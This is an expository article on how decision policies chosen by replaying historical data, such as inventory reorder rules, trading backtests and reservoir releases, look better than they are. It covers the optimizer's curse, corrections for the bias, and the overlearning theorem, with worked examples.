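# Overfitting of Decision Policies Optimised on Historical Data

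## What does it mean to optimise a decision policy on historical data?

A decision policy is overfitted when someone picks a rule for repeated decisions because it did well on past data, but part of that success came from chance features of that data, so the rule does worse on new data. This happens wherever people make decisions in sequence under uncertainty and keep records, as shops do when they reorder goods, dam operators when they release water and investors when they rebalance a portfolio. Nobody knows next year's demand, inflows or prices, so a common method is to *replay* the past by computing how each candidate rule would have performed on the values that actually occurred, and then keep the best one. Operations researchers call this sample average approximation and statisticians call it empirical risk minimisation, but the plainer name *empirical optimisation* covers both.

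### A shop with one product

Each morning a shop owner counts the stock of a single product and decides how many units to order. For simplicity, we assume the order arrives immediately, before any customers do. Unsold units stay on the shelf for the next day. If the shop runs out, customers wait for the next delivery, and their unfilled orders count as negative stock.

The stock at the start of day $t$ is the *state* $x_t$, the part of the present that matters for what comes next. The order $q_t$ is the *decision*. Demand $d_t$ is the *disturbance*, a random input that the owner does not control. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps what the owner knows in the morning to an order. The state changes overnight according to the *state update*

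$$x_{t+1} = x_t + q_t - d_t ,$$

and the day costs

$$c_t = K\cdot \mathbb{1}[q_t>0] + h\max(x_{t+1},0) + b\max(-x_{t+1},0),$$

where $K$ is a fixed charge per delivery, $h$ the cost of holding one unsold unit overnight and $b$ the penalty for each unit still owed to a customer. A large order today saves a delivery charge later and costs shelf space in the meantime, which is why the owner cannot judge the days one at a time. Xie, Ma and Xin (2026), in *VC Theory for Inventory Policies*, use the same model with a delivery delay, and their state therefore also lists the orders still on their way.

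Now fix a starting stock, a policy and a *history* $\mathbf d=(d_1,\dots,d_T)$, meaning one observed sequence of demands. The policy gives the first order, the update gives the next morning's stock, the policy gives the second order, and so on to day $T$. Nothing random remains, so the average daily cost is an ordinary function of the policy and the history:

$$\ell(\pi,\mathbf d)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t .$$

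Suppose $K=5$, $h=1$, $b=4$, the shop starts with no stock, and demand over six days is 3, 7, 4, 5, 2, 6. The owner follows an *(s, S) policy*, ordering enough to bring the stock up to $S$ whenever it is below the reorder point $s$. With $s=5$ and $S=10$, the replay runs as follows.

| Day | Morning stock | Order | Demand | Evening stock | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
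| 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The total is 39 for $S=10$, or 6.5 a day. With $S=9$ and the same reorder point the total is 38, so on this history the owner should prefer $S=9$. One more customer on day four would raise that day's demand to 6 and change the totals to 42 for $S=9$ and 38 for $S=10$, reversing the preference.

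Both rules use only what the owner could have known each morning. A rule that used demand from later in the history would be *anticipative*, and no real shop could follow it.

### Why the past can be replayed

The table depends on two facts. The owner's orders had no influence on how many customers came, and the owner knows how to calculate changes in stock. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri et al., 2023) defines a class of problems by these two conditions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions.) In the paper's model, the next disturbance may depend on earlier disturbances but not on the decisions, and the decision maker knows both the state update and the cost. The paper's main application is placing virtual machines on a cloud operator's servers, where the placement does not, to a first approximation,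 affect which requests arrive next.

They illustrate the benefit with a sailor who must choose between two routes before knowing the wind. In an east wind, which blows 49% of the time, the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. In a west wind, they take 50 and 51. A sailor who learns by trial and error finds out only how long the chosen route took. One who has logged the wind and knows the boat can compute how long both routes would have taken on every past trip, and find that the first averages 74.5 units and the second 26.5. Similarly, the shop's owner can use demands logged under the old ordering rule to compute what any new rule would have cost, without trying it.

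Investment has the same structure as long as the investor is small. Reppen and Soner (2022), in *Deep Empirical Risk Minimization in finance*, write the update of an investor's wealth as

$$X_{t+1} = (1+r)X_t + \pi_t\cdot(Z_{t+1}-r\mathbf 1),$$

where $\pi_t$ is here the list of amounts held in each stock, $Z_{t+1}$ the stocks' returns and $r$ the interest rate. A small investor's trades leave the returns alone, so anyone with the price record can work out what another strategy would have earned. They contrast this with many engineering problems, where a change in the control changes the physical trajectory and calls for a new observation or simulation.

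A large trader is closer to the engineering case. Heavy buying pushes the price up, so the recorded prices depend partly on the old trades, and a different strategy would have led to different prices. The trader can include this price impact in the state update and replay only the price movement that the trades did not cause. The replay is then only as accurate as the impact model, and more price data of the same kind will not by itself reveal a mistake in that model.

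Even for shops, demand may depend on the stocking policy. Tayur (2012), in *Planned spontaneity for better product availability*, quotes a 1958 remark by Arrow, Karlin and Scarf that nearly all work on inventory theory assumed firms could not control demand. He also describes firms that hold stock in order to create demand. When Caterpillar entered the market for smaller machines in the late 1990s, it aimed to win customers from an established rival by making machines available quickly. Demand recorded under a policy of holding little stock would have been a poor guide to how well that plan would work.

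A more ordinary problem is that shops tend to record sales, which can understate demand. Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi (2017), in *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem*, point out that managers almost never have demand data and that their ordering decisions affect what they learn. Sales equal demand when there is enough stock, and equal the stock otherwise (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026). Suppose the customers in the example leave instead of waiting when stock runs out. On day two the shop opened with seven units and sold all seven, but seven people may have come, or twelve. The owner can still compute what a smaller stock would have sold that day, but cannot tell whether an eighth unit would have sold. An owner who treats recorded sales as demand will underrate larger orders, and replaying the log will not correct that. Xie and colleagues assume fully observed demand,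 which they call a tractable starting point, so their guarantees do not automatically carry over to a shop that logs only sales.

### Historical cost, expected cost and the errors between them

Suppose the *record*, all the past data available, consists of $N$ histories $\mathbf d_1,\dots,\mathbf d_N$, and the same source generated each of them independently. The *historical cost* of a policy is its average over the record, and its *expected cost* is its average over fresh histories from that source:

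$$\hat C(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi,\mathbf d_i),\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[\ell(\pi,\mathbf d)\big].$$

The owner can compute a policy's historical cost, but nobody can directly observe what the owner will pay in the long run. Empirical optimisation fixes a *policy class* $\Pi$, such as all (s, S) policies, and picks the member $\hat\pi$ with the lowest historical cost.

The *generalisation gap* of a policy is $C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)$, the amount by which the record flatters it. The *excess cost* of the chosen policy is $C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})$, where $\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the best of all policies that respect the order in which information arrives. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy inside the class, the excess cost splits in two:

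$$C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})=\underbrace{C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{C(\pi^*)-C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})}_{\text{approximation error}} .$$

Estimation error comes from choosing the wrong policy in the class because the historical record is finite. More data does not reduce approximation error, which occurs when the class lacks the best policy.

Suppose the chosen rule cost 6.3 a day on the historical data and will cost 7.1 on new data, where the best rule in the class would cost 6.9 and the best rule of any kind 6.6. The generalisation gap is 7.1 − 6.3 = 0.8. The excess cost is 7.1 − 6.6 = 0.5, made up of 0.2 estimation error (7.1 − 6.9) and 0.3 approximation error (6.9 − 6.6). An owner who budgeted for 6.3 would overspend by 0.8 a day, but choosing the best rule in the class would have saved only 0.2, so a large generalisation gap does not prove that the choice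 was bad.

There is a link between the two quantities, though, which Xie and colleagues derive by adding and subtracting historical costs:

$$C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)=\big[C(\hat\pi)-\hat C(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat C(\hat\pi)-\hat C(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat C(\pi^*)-C(\pi^*)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gap of the chosen policy. The second is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the lowest historical cost in the class. The third averages to zero over all the records the source might have produced, because the choice of $\pi^*$ does not depend on the record. The average estimation error is therefore at most the average gap, so a small average gap guarantees a small average estimation error. Their term "generalization error" means the largest gap of any policy in the class, which is a stricter measure than the gap of one policy.

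The approximation error depends on the policy class and on how demand is generated. Xie and colleagues list the classical cases in which it vanishes. If deliveries carry no fixed charge and demand is independent from day to day with an unchanging distribution, a *base-stock policy*, which tops the stock up to one fixed level $S$ every day, is optimal. If the distribution varies over time but the days remain independent, the shop needs a separate level for each day. With a fixed delivery charge and an unchanging distribution, an (s, S) policy becomes optimal as the horizon grows. Real demand is seldom independent from day to day, so even the best policy in each of these three classes may be suboptimal.

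### Many histories or one

The formulas above need $N$ separate histories, each of length $T$. Xie and colleagues suggest using the demands for $N$ similar products over the same weeks, $N$ yearly records of one product, or the full sales lives of $N$ past editions of a magazine or video game. Ban, in *Confidence Intervals for Data-driven Inventory Policies with Demand Censoring*, likewise assumes the decision maker has data from $n$ past selling seasons. Demand within a season may be correlated in any way, as long as the seasons are independent.

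Often there is only one long history, as with a river or a stock market. The historical cost is then the average of $c_t$ along that path, and the target is the long-run average cost. Cutting a ten-year log into ten yearly histories gives ten independent samples only if one year has no bearing on the next, and a drought or a recession can easily last longer than a year.

Three properties of the source decide how much a single history can teach.

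A source is *stationary* if its statistical properties do not change over time. Ice cream sales, for example, are not stationary because they vary with the season.

A stationary process is *ergodic* if averages along one history converge to the expected values. Suppose a coin toss on the day the shop opens decides whether a railway station is built next door. Demand stays around 8 a day forever with the station, and around 3 without it. Before the result is known, the process is stationary, with an expected demand of 5.5 a day. But it is not ergodic, because any one shop's average will settle near 8 or near 3, however long the owner waits.

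*Mixing* is a stronger condition than ergodicity. It requires parts of a history to become nearly independent as the time between them grows, often at a stated rate. Demand that alternates between 3 and 7 forever, with a coin toss deciding which comes first, is stationary and ergodic, since every history averages 5. It is not mixing, because today's demand determines demand on every later day.

### Where the practice came from

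The textbook way to find an (s, S) policy was to fit a probability distribution to past demand and then compute the $s$ and $S$ that were optimal for that distribution. Iyer and Schrage (1992), in *Analysis of the Deterministic (s, S) Inventory Problem*, skipped the distribution fitting. They treated the original demands $d_1,\dots,d_n$ as known and looked for the pair that would have minimised the total setup, holding and backorder costs. Their paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding this pair and compares the direct method with distribution fitting for different amounts of data, assumptions about the distribution and order lead times. The comparison uses long-term average cost, which is the right measure because no pair can have a lower total cost on the original demands than the one the direct method finds.

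Simulation specialists developed a similar method, but they usually started with a model of demand and wanted good policy settings for it. Fu and Healy, in *Techniques for optimization via simulation* (1997), compared two ways of finding those settings for an (s, S) system. Gradient methods estimate how the cost responds to a small change in the settings, then adjust the settings to lower it, often slowly. Retrospective methods fix a batch of simulated outcomes and optimise over them as if they were known, which can take heavy computation. With recorded demands in place of simulated ones, the retrospective method becomes the approach of Iyer and Schrage.

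Glasserman and Tayur (1995), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Base-Stock Levels in Multiechelon Production-Inventory Systems*, took the gradient approach. They estimated the derivatives of inventory cost with respect to base-stock levels in multistage systems with limited production capacity, and used them to tune part of a major computer maker's assembly and distribution system. Xie and colleagues trace the idea of simulating on available trajectories back to this paper, but Iyer and Schrage, who published three years earlier, have a better claim to the idea of replaying recorded demand.

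*Finite Perturbation Analysis Methods for Optimization of Periodic (s,S) Inventory Control Systems* (Mert, 2008) shows why such tuning is awkward. Raising $s$ and $S$ together by one unit increases every evening's stock by one and leaves the order dates unchanged, but changing the distance between them can move the order dates. In the six-day example, lowering $S$ from 10 to 9 leaves the three deliveries where they were, but at $S=8$ the stock on the fourth morning falls below the reorder point, a fourth delivery goes out, and the total jumps from 38 to 46. Historical cost can therefore jump after a small change in the policy, and where the jumps occur depends on the particular demands in the record.

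Water engineers similarly ran proposed reservoirs through recorded river flows, with storage as the state, inflow as the disturbance and the release as the decision. Traders call replaying a rule on past prices a backtest. Reppen and Soner study a recent version in which the policy is a neural network and the record is a set of simulated or observed return paths. The objective has hardly changed. *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026) still replaces the unknown expected cost of an inventory policy with its average cost over $N$ demand paths of length $T$.

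## Why does the best policy on past data look better than it is?

If the shop owner fixes a policy before looking at the record, its historical cost will overestimate its expected cost on some records and underestimate it on others, but will be right on average. If the owner picks the policy because its historical cost is low, that cost will tend to be an underestimate, because the choice favours policies that were lucky on that record.

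### A short proof

Let $\pi^*$ again be the best policy in the class $\Pi$. On every possible record,

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\hat C(\pi)\le \hat C(\pi^*),$$

because $\pi^*$ is one of the candidates. Now average both sides over all the records that the source might have produced. The choice of $\pi^*$ does not depend on the record, so the right side averages to its expected cost:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\hat C(\pi)\Big]\le C(\pi^*)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}C(\pi).$$

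The inequality is strict whenever some other policy sometimes beats $\pi^*$ on the historical data. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, point out that the result holds even if the cost is not smooth, the decisions are whole numbers, or the histories are not independent, as long as the historical cost of each fixed policy is an unbiased estimate of its true cost.

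They also prove that, with independent histories, the bias never grows as data accumulate. A record of $N+1$ histories contains $N+1$ smaller records, each leaving out one history. A single policy chosen for the whole record cannot do better on it than policies chosen separately for each smaller record do, on average, on their own records.

The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ also cannot have a lower expected cost than $\pi^*$, so on average

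$$\mathbb E\big[\hat C(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\; C(\pi^*)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[C(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The distance between the two ends is the average generalisation gap of the chosen policy, and it combines two separate harms. The left part is optimism, since the owner expects a lower cost than even the best policy in the class would achieve. The right part is the estimation error, a real loss to the owner. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the same split for companies that test several treatments and deploy the one with the best results. They call the whole distance the "selective winner's curse", the optimism the "global winner's curse" and the estimation error "regret".

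### One order and ten past days

A one-period problem is simple enough to work out both harms exactly. The shop orders once, sells for a day and starts again from nothing. Demand is uniform on $[0,1]$ (in thousands of units, say), each unit left over costs 1 and each unit short costs 9. An order of $x$ then has expected cost

$$c(x)=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac92(1-x)^2=0.45+5(x-0.9)^2 .$$

The best order is therefore 0.9, with an expected cost of 0.45.

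An owner who does not know the distribution has $N$ past demands. Raising the order slightly costs 1 for every past day when demand was at or below it and saves 9 for every day when demand was above it, so the owner should keep raising it until it covers at least nine tenths of the past demands. *From Contextual Data to Newsvendor Decisions* (2023) gives the general rule, which is to order the $\lceil qN\rceil$-th smallest past demand, where $q$ is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs, here 0.9. With ten past days, that is the ninth smallest.

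The historical cost of this order follows from the spacing of the demands. Ten independent uniform draws cut the interval into eleven gaps, each 1/11 long on average. The ninth smallest demand is one gap above the eighth, two above the seventh and so on down to eight above the first, which makes 36 gaps of leftover stock. The tenth demand is one gap above the order, and a shortage costs nine times as much, so it adds 9. The average over ten days is

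$$\frac{36+9}{10}\cdot\frac1{11}\approx0.409 .$$

For the expected cost we need the mean and the variance of the order itself. The $r$-th smallest of $N$ uniform draws has mean $r/(N+1)$ and variance $r(N+1-r)/\big((N+1)^2(N+2)\big)$. For the ninth of ten these are 0.818 and 0.0124, so

$$\mathbb E[c(\hat x)]=0.45+5\big[(0.818-0.9)^2+0.0124\big]\approx0.545 .$$

About a third of the extra 0.095 comes from ordering too little on average, and the rest comes from the order varying from record to record. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) gives a formula for the same quantity that holds for any demand distribution.

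When $N$ is a multiple of ten, the two averages simplify to $0.45\,\frac{N}{N+1}$ and $0.45\Big[1+\frac{N+18}{(N+1)(N+2)}\Big]$.

| Past demands | Mean order | Mean historical cost | Best possible expected cost | Mean expected cost of the chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.409 | 0.450 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.455 |
| 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.4496 | 0.450 | 0.4505 |

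With ten past days of data, the owner expects to pay 0.409 but pays 0.545. Optimism accounts for 0.041 of the difference and a worse order for 0.095. With a hundred days, these shrink to about 0.004 and 0.005.

In this example, any order between the ninth and tenth smallest demands has the same historical cost, because the extra leftovers on nine days exactly cancel the smaller shortage on the tenth. An owner who always ordered the largest of the ten past demands would have the same historical cost of 0.409 and pay only 0.485 on average, but the historical costs give no reason to prefer that order.

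### Searching among many policies

Suppose the owner replays $n$ equally good policies, and the errors in their historical costs are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error (the typical size of an error). With probability $F(v)^n$, no policy looks more than $v$ standard errors cheaper than it really is, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. For a thousand policies, this probability is one half at $v\approx3.2$, and the policy with the lowest historical cost looks on average 3.24 standard errors cheaper than it really is. If the record holds 25 yearly histories, and a policy's average daily cost has a standard deviation of 1 across years, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$. The chosen policy then appears to save about 0.65 a day on average, but its real saving is zero.

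The overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies compared. It is 0.56 standard errors for two policies, 1.54 for ten and about 4.9 for a million.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because the owner replays every policy on the same record. A year without demand spikes makes nearly all the policies look cheap. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates how this affects the bias with two equally valuable options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overestimated 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks it. If the errors always coincide, the chosen option is equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated, so the bias disappears.

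The same reasoning applies when the policies' errors are partly correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, we can split each error into a part that all policies share and a part of its own. The shared part shifts every historical cost equally, so it doesn't affect which policy looks best, and it averages to zero. The optimism therefore comes only from the separate parts, and is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be if the errors were independent. With $\rho=0.9$, a thousand policies produce about 1.03 standard errors of optimism, the same as four policies with independent errors.

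In the ordering example, the owner chooses among infinitely many orders, but the optimism with ten past days (0.041) is only half the standard error of a fixed order's historical cost (0.082). Relative to the standard error, that is less optimism than with two independent policies. Orders of 0.88 and 0.90 cost nearly the same on almost every day, so having both to choose from adds little optimism.

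The best policy looks even better than it is when the policies' costs are negatively correlated. Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, give an example that can be read as a bet on a price. The decision is a position $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the cost is $x$ times a normal random variable with mean zero and variance one, so every position has an expected cost of zero. Empirical optimisation picks $1$ or $-1$, whichever had the lower historical cost, and the expected historical cost of that choice is $-0.80/\sqrt N$ per period, where $N$ is the number of periods. With 100 periods, the bettor sees an average gain of 0.08 per period from a bet whose expected gain is zero.

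This bias shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, much more slowly than the $1/N$ of the ordering example, because many policies are tied for best. When one policy is clearly best, more data soon identify it, but when many are equally good, chance alone determines which one looks best, however long the record. Bayraksan and Morton note that problems with many nearly optimal solutions are pervasive. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) also reports numerical experiments in which the bias fell slowly in many cases and could remain significant with large samples.

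### The optimizer's curse and its corrections

Smith and Winkler named the general phenomenon the optimizer's curse. They were writing about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Their theorem is the one proved above with the signs reversed. Even if every estimate is unbiased, a decision maker who always picks the highest should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate.

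Smith and Winkler also considered three options that differ in true value, at $-\Delta$, $0$ and $\Delta$, with estimates that have a standard error of 1. A simulation error made their 2006 article understate the disappointment, so the figures here come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The mean disappointment is largest at $\Delta=0$, where it is 0.85, but no choice there is wrong because the options are equally good. At $\Delta=1$ it is 0.54 (the article had 0.22), and the decision maker chooses wrongly 27% of the time. Each wrong choice gives up at least 1 in true value, so at least half of the 0.54 is a real loss. At $\Delta=3$ the mean disappointment is only 0.07.

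Their correction is Bayesian. Before seeing the estimates, the decision maker states a prior distribution for the true values, then combines it with the estimates and chooses by the resulting posterior means. For a policy with historical cost $\hat C$ and standard error $\sigma$, and a normal prior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the corrected cost is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat C-m).$$

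The noisier the historical cost, the closer the corrected cost moves to $m$. If all policies have the same $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, their ranking does not change and the owner merely gets a more sober number. With unequal noise the ranking can change. Suppose experience suggests that rules for this kind of shop cost about 7 a day, give or take 0.5. A rule that keeps little stock cost 6.0 on the record, but its cost depends heavily on rare demand spikes, so its standard error is 0.87. A more cautious rule cost 6.2 with a standard error of 0.29. The corrected costs are about 6.75 and 6.40, and the cautious rule wins. (This treats each policy separately. Strongly correlated errors call for a joint calculation.)

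The prior is the weak point. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks where these distributions come from. A chain that has launched dozens of ordering rules can compare each rule's cost when replayed on past data with its actual cost after launch, but a shop choosing its first rule has to guess.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, avoid the prior by estimating the generalisation gap directly. For a rule with one adjustable number, they divide the mean squared slope of the cost at the best setting by $N$ times the curvature of the expected cost. In the ordering example, the slope is $+1$ on 90% of days and $-9$ on the others, so its mean square is 9. The curvature is 10, so the estimated gap is $0.9/N$. With 100 past demands, the estimate is 0.0090 and the exact gap is 0.0096. With ten, the estimate is 0.09 and the exact gap is 0.136,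 so the correction is less accurate when there is little data, which is when the owner needs it most. The owner also has to estimate the curvature, which depends on the density of demand near the best order.

The formula adds up more terms when the policy has more adjustable numbers, so the gap tends to grow. Binding constraints on the decision can only reduce the gap. The derivation assumes that the cost has no jumps and that the estimate converges to one best setting. The cost of an (s, S) policy has jumps, which violates the first assumption, and the bet on a price violates the second.

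Both corrections deal with the average error. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2024) instead considers *out-of-sample disappointment*, the probability that the chosen decision's expected cost exceeds its predicted cost. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that collecting more data does not make this probability vanish under empirical optimisation. In the ordering example, a normal approximation gives roughly 64% with 100 past demands, and the probability falls towards 50% as more are collected. Even a policy fixed in advance would disappoint about half the time, because an unbiased estimate with symmetric errors is too low half the time.

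To bring the chance of disappointment well below one half, the owner has to deliberately overestimate the cost. Sutter and colleagues look for the lowest predictions that still make this chance shrink exponentially, at a rate the owner chooses. Their solution is to judge each decision by its worst expected cost over distributions close to the observed one, which is a form of robust optimisation. The safety margin differs between decisions, so unlike a fixed surcharge it can change which decision is chosen.

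### When optimism leaves the choice alone

Adding the same amount to every policy's historical cost changes the forecast but not the choice of policy. The owner's loss depends only on which policy is chosen, so an optimistic estimate does no harm by itself if that policy is the right one. In simulated experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected averages were best for picking the winner whenever the treatments differed, although other methods often estimated the winner's value better. Uncorrected averages use all the data to choose a treatment, whereas some corrections hold data back or add noise.

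The best policy's historical cost can lead the owner to a bad decision when they compare it with a figure from outside the search. Suppose a supplier offers to manage the stock for a flat 0.48 a day. An owner with ten past demands sees a historical cost of about 0.409, declines the offer, and then pays about 0.545. A company deciding whether a new policy justifies the cost of switching can make the same mistake.

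Published research is also exposed to this bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two evaluated their learned policy with an outcome model estimated from data, a method prone to this bias. The problem remained even when an accurate model, randomised data and sample splitting were combined. Replaying policies on past data with known costs requires no estimated outcome model, but choosing the policy with the lowest cost still introduces bias.

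Optimism can also distort the choice between the winners of searches of different sizes. Suppose one class has ten equally good policies and another has a thousand, with independent errors of the same size. On average, the winners look 1.54 and 3.24 standard errors better than they are. Even if every policy in the larger class is 1.5 standard errors worse than those in the smaller class, the larger class's winner will on average have the lower historical cost.

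## How can a policy learn to anticipate the past?

The shop's demands over the six days were 3, 7, 4, 5, 2 and 6, and the better of the two reorder rules cost 38. An owner who had known all six demands in advance would have ordered 3 units on the first day, 11 on the second, 7 on the fourth and 6 on the sixth. That plan costs 26, the lowest possible total, made up of 20 for four deliveries and 6 for units kept overnight. We call a planner who knows a whole history in advance a *clairvoyant*.

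Suppose the owner orders 3 units on the opening day. After that, the owner orders 11 if yesterday's demand was 3, 7 if it was 4, 6 if it was 2, and otherwise nothing. This rule uses only yesterday's demand, so any shop could follow it. Yet a replay on the six days produces the same orders as the clairvoyant's and the same total of 26. No two of the first five demands are equal, so yesterday's demand identifies the day, and whoever wrote the rule chose each order knowing the demand that followed. In a new week, a demand of 3 would give the owner no reason to order 11 units the next day.

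The owner with ten past demands in the one-day problem could not do this, because a single order had to serve all ten days. A policy for a sequence of decisions can prescribe a different decision for every situation. A history accumulates detail as it unfolds, so almost every moment in the record soon differs from every other. If the policy class is rich enough, empirical optimisation can choose a separate decision for each moment, and the historical cost falls towards what a clairvoyant would have paid.

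### Two demands and one production decision

Reppen and Soner illustrate this with a production problem adapted from Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt (2018), *A data-driven approach to multi-stage stochastic linear optimization*. A producer sees a first demand $Z_1$, such as preorders, chooses a quantity $a$, and then receives a second demand $Z_2$. The penalty is the square of the final stock, $(a-Z_1-Z_2)^2$.

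Suppose $Z_2$ is independent of $Z_1$, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. The best policy is to produce $Z_1+10$, and its expected cost is the variance of $Z_2$, which is 16. The producer doesn't know the mean, but has a record of past products.

| Past product | First demand | Second demand | Best policy produces | Memorising policy produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 12 | 31 | 33 |
| B | 34 | 5 | 44 | 39 |
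| C | 48 | 9 | 58 | 57 |
| D | 55 | 14 | 65 | 69 |

The last column is each product's total demand. A policy that produces 33 after 21 preorders, 39 after 34 and so on has a historical cost of 0, while the best policy has a historical cost of 11.5. Both policies take only the first demand as input.

The memorising policy's cost on new products depends on how it treats first demands that fall between the recorded ones. Suppose it finds the past product with the closest first demand and assumes that the second demand will be the same as that product's. For a new product with 35 preorders, it copies product B and makes 40 units. If the second demand turns out to be 13, the producer is 8 short and pays 64, whereas the best policy would have been 3 short and paid 9. The error is the difference between two independent draws of $Z_2$, so its mean square is twice the variance of $Z_2$, or 32. A longer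 record supplies a closer match for the first demand, but the matched product still contributes only one random second demand, so the average cost on new data stays at 32 however many products the record holds.

The producer can avoid this with a policy that adds the average second demand of the $k$ products with the closest first demands. The policy's mean historical cost is $16(1-1/k)$ and its expected cost is $16(1+1/k)$.

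| Second demand estimated from | Mean historical cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The closest product | 0 | 32 |
| The 10 closest products | 14.4 | 17.6 |
| All 100 products on record | 15.84 | 16.16 |
| The true mean | 16 | 16 |

Using all the products amounts to choosing one number, as in the one-day ordering problem, and both errors then disappear as data accumulate. Empirical optimisation over all possible policies picks the policy in the first row, because no policy can have a historical cost below 0.

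In the original version by Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt, units cost \$1 each if made after the preorders and \$2 each if made later, and the supplier must meet all demand. Their memorising rule makes exactly the total demanded if preorders match a recorded figure, and otherwise makes nothing, early or late. No other rule has a lower historical cost. That cost converges to the mean total demand, which is also the average cost for a supplier who knew demand in advance. But if preorders can take any value in a continuous range, a new product matches a recorded figure with probability zero, so the supplier never serves any new customers.

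### The overlearning theorem

Reppen and Soner prove that the same thing happens in general, and they call it overlearning. Their theorem fixes a record of $N$ histories $\mathbf z_1,\dots,\mathbf z_N$ and considers a sequence of ever richer policy classes $\Pi_1,\Pi_2,\dots$. It needs three assumptions. No two histories share the same disturbance at the same time. The classes eventually approximate any bounded continuous policy at every point, as neural networks of growing size do. The state update and the cost are bounded and continuous. Then

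$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\ \inf_{\pi\in\Pi_k}\hat C(\pi)\;=\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \inf_{\mathbf q}\ \ell(\mathbf q,\mathbf z_i),$$

where $\mathbf q=(q_1,\dots,q_T)$ is a fixed list of decisions and "inf" is the lowest value that can be reached or approached. The right side is the clairvoyant's average cost on the record. The proof has five steps.

1. No policy can beat the clairvoyant on the record. On any one history, a policy ends up making some list of decisions, and the clairvoyant has already chosen the cheapest list for that history.
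2. Write down the clairvoyant's list for each history (or, if no list is cheapest, one within a tiny margin of the lowest cost).
3. At each time, the $N$ histories show $N$ different disturbances. Draw a smooth curve that passes through the clairvoyant's decision for each history at that history's disturbance. The curves for all the times together make up a policy that needs only the date and the latest disturbance.
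4. Replay this policy on one of the histories. Its first decision is the clairvoyant's, so the next state is also the clairvoyant's, and so is the next decision, and so on to the end. The costs are therefore equal.
5. A rich enough class contains a policy close to this one at every point. Because the update and the cost are continuous, its historical cost is close as well.

A second theorem lets the record grow. Take any fixed anticipative rule. The clairvoyant's average cost on the record is no higher than that rule's, and by the law of large numbers the rule's average converges to its expected cost as independent histories accumulate. Baros, Cohen and Reisinger (2025), in *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments*, restate the result as a chain of inequalities, which in the notation used here is

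$$\limsup_{N\to\infty}\ \lim_{k\to\infty}\ \inf_{\pi\in\Pi_k}\hat C(\pi)\;\le\;\inf_{g\ \text{anticipative}}\mathbb E[\ell(g,\mathbf z)]\;<\;\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E[\ell(\pi,\mathbf z)].$$

The last term covers only policies that use information in the order it arrives, and the inequality is strict whenever foresight would improve the result. They describe the cause as information leaking from the future during training. They also write that the trained policy outperforms the best anticipative control for the historical record. This is slightly too strong, because step 1 shows that the policy can at most match that control on the record.

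Every policy in the classes bases each decision only on information available at the time, so none can have an expected cost below the last term. The generalisation gap in this limit is therefore at least the value of foresight, which is the variance of $Z_2$ in the production example. The theorem does not determine how far the expected cost rises above the last term.

It matters that the class grows first and the record second. If the class stays fixed while the record grows, Reppen and Soner show that the historical cost and the expected cost of the chosen policy both converge to the expected cost of the best policy in the class, provided the class is not too complex. How many histories a given class needs is a separate question. (One way to measure the error without restricting the class is the nested distance of Pflug and Pichler, which compares distributions of histories while taking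 account of what is known when.)

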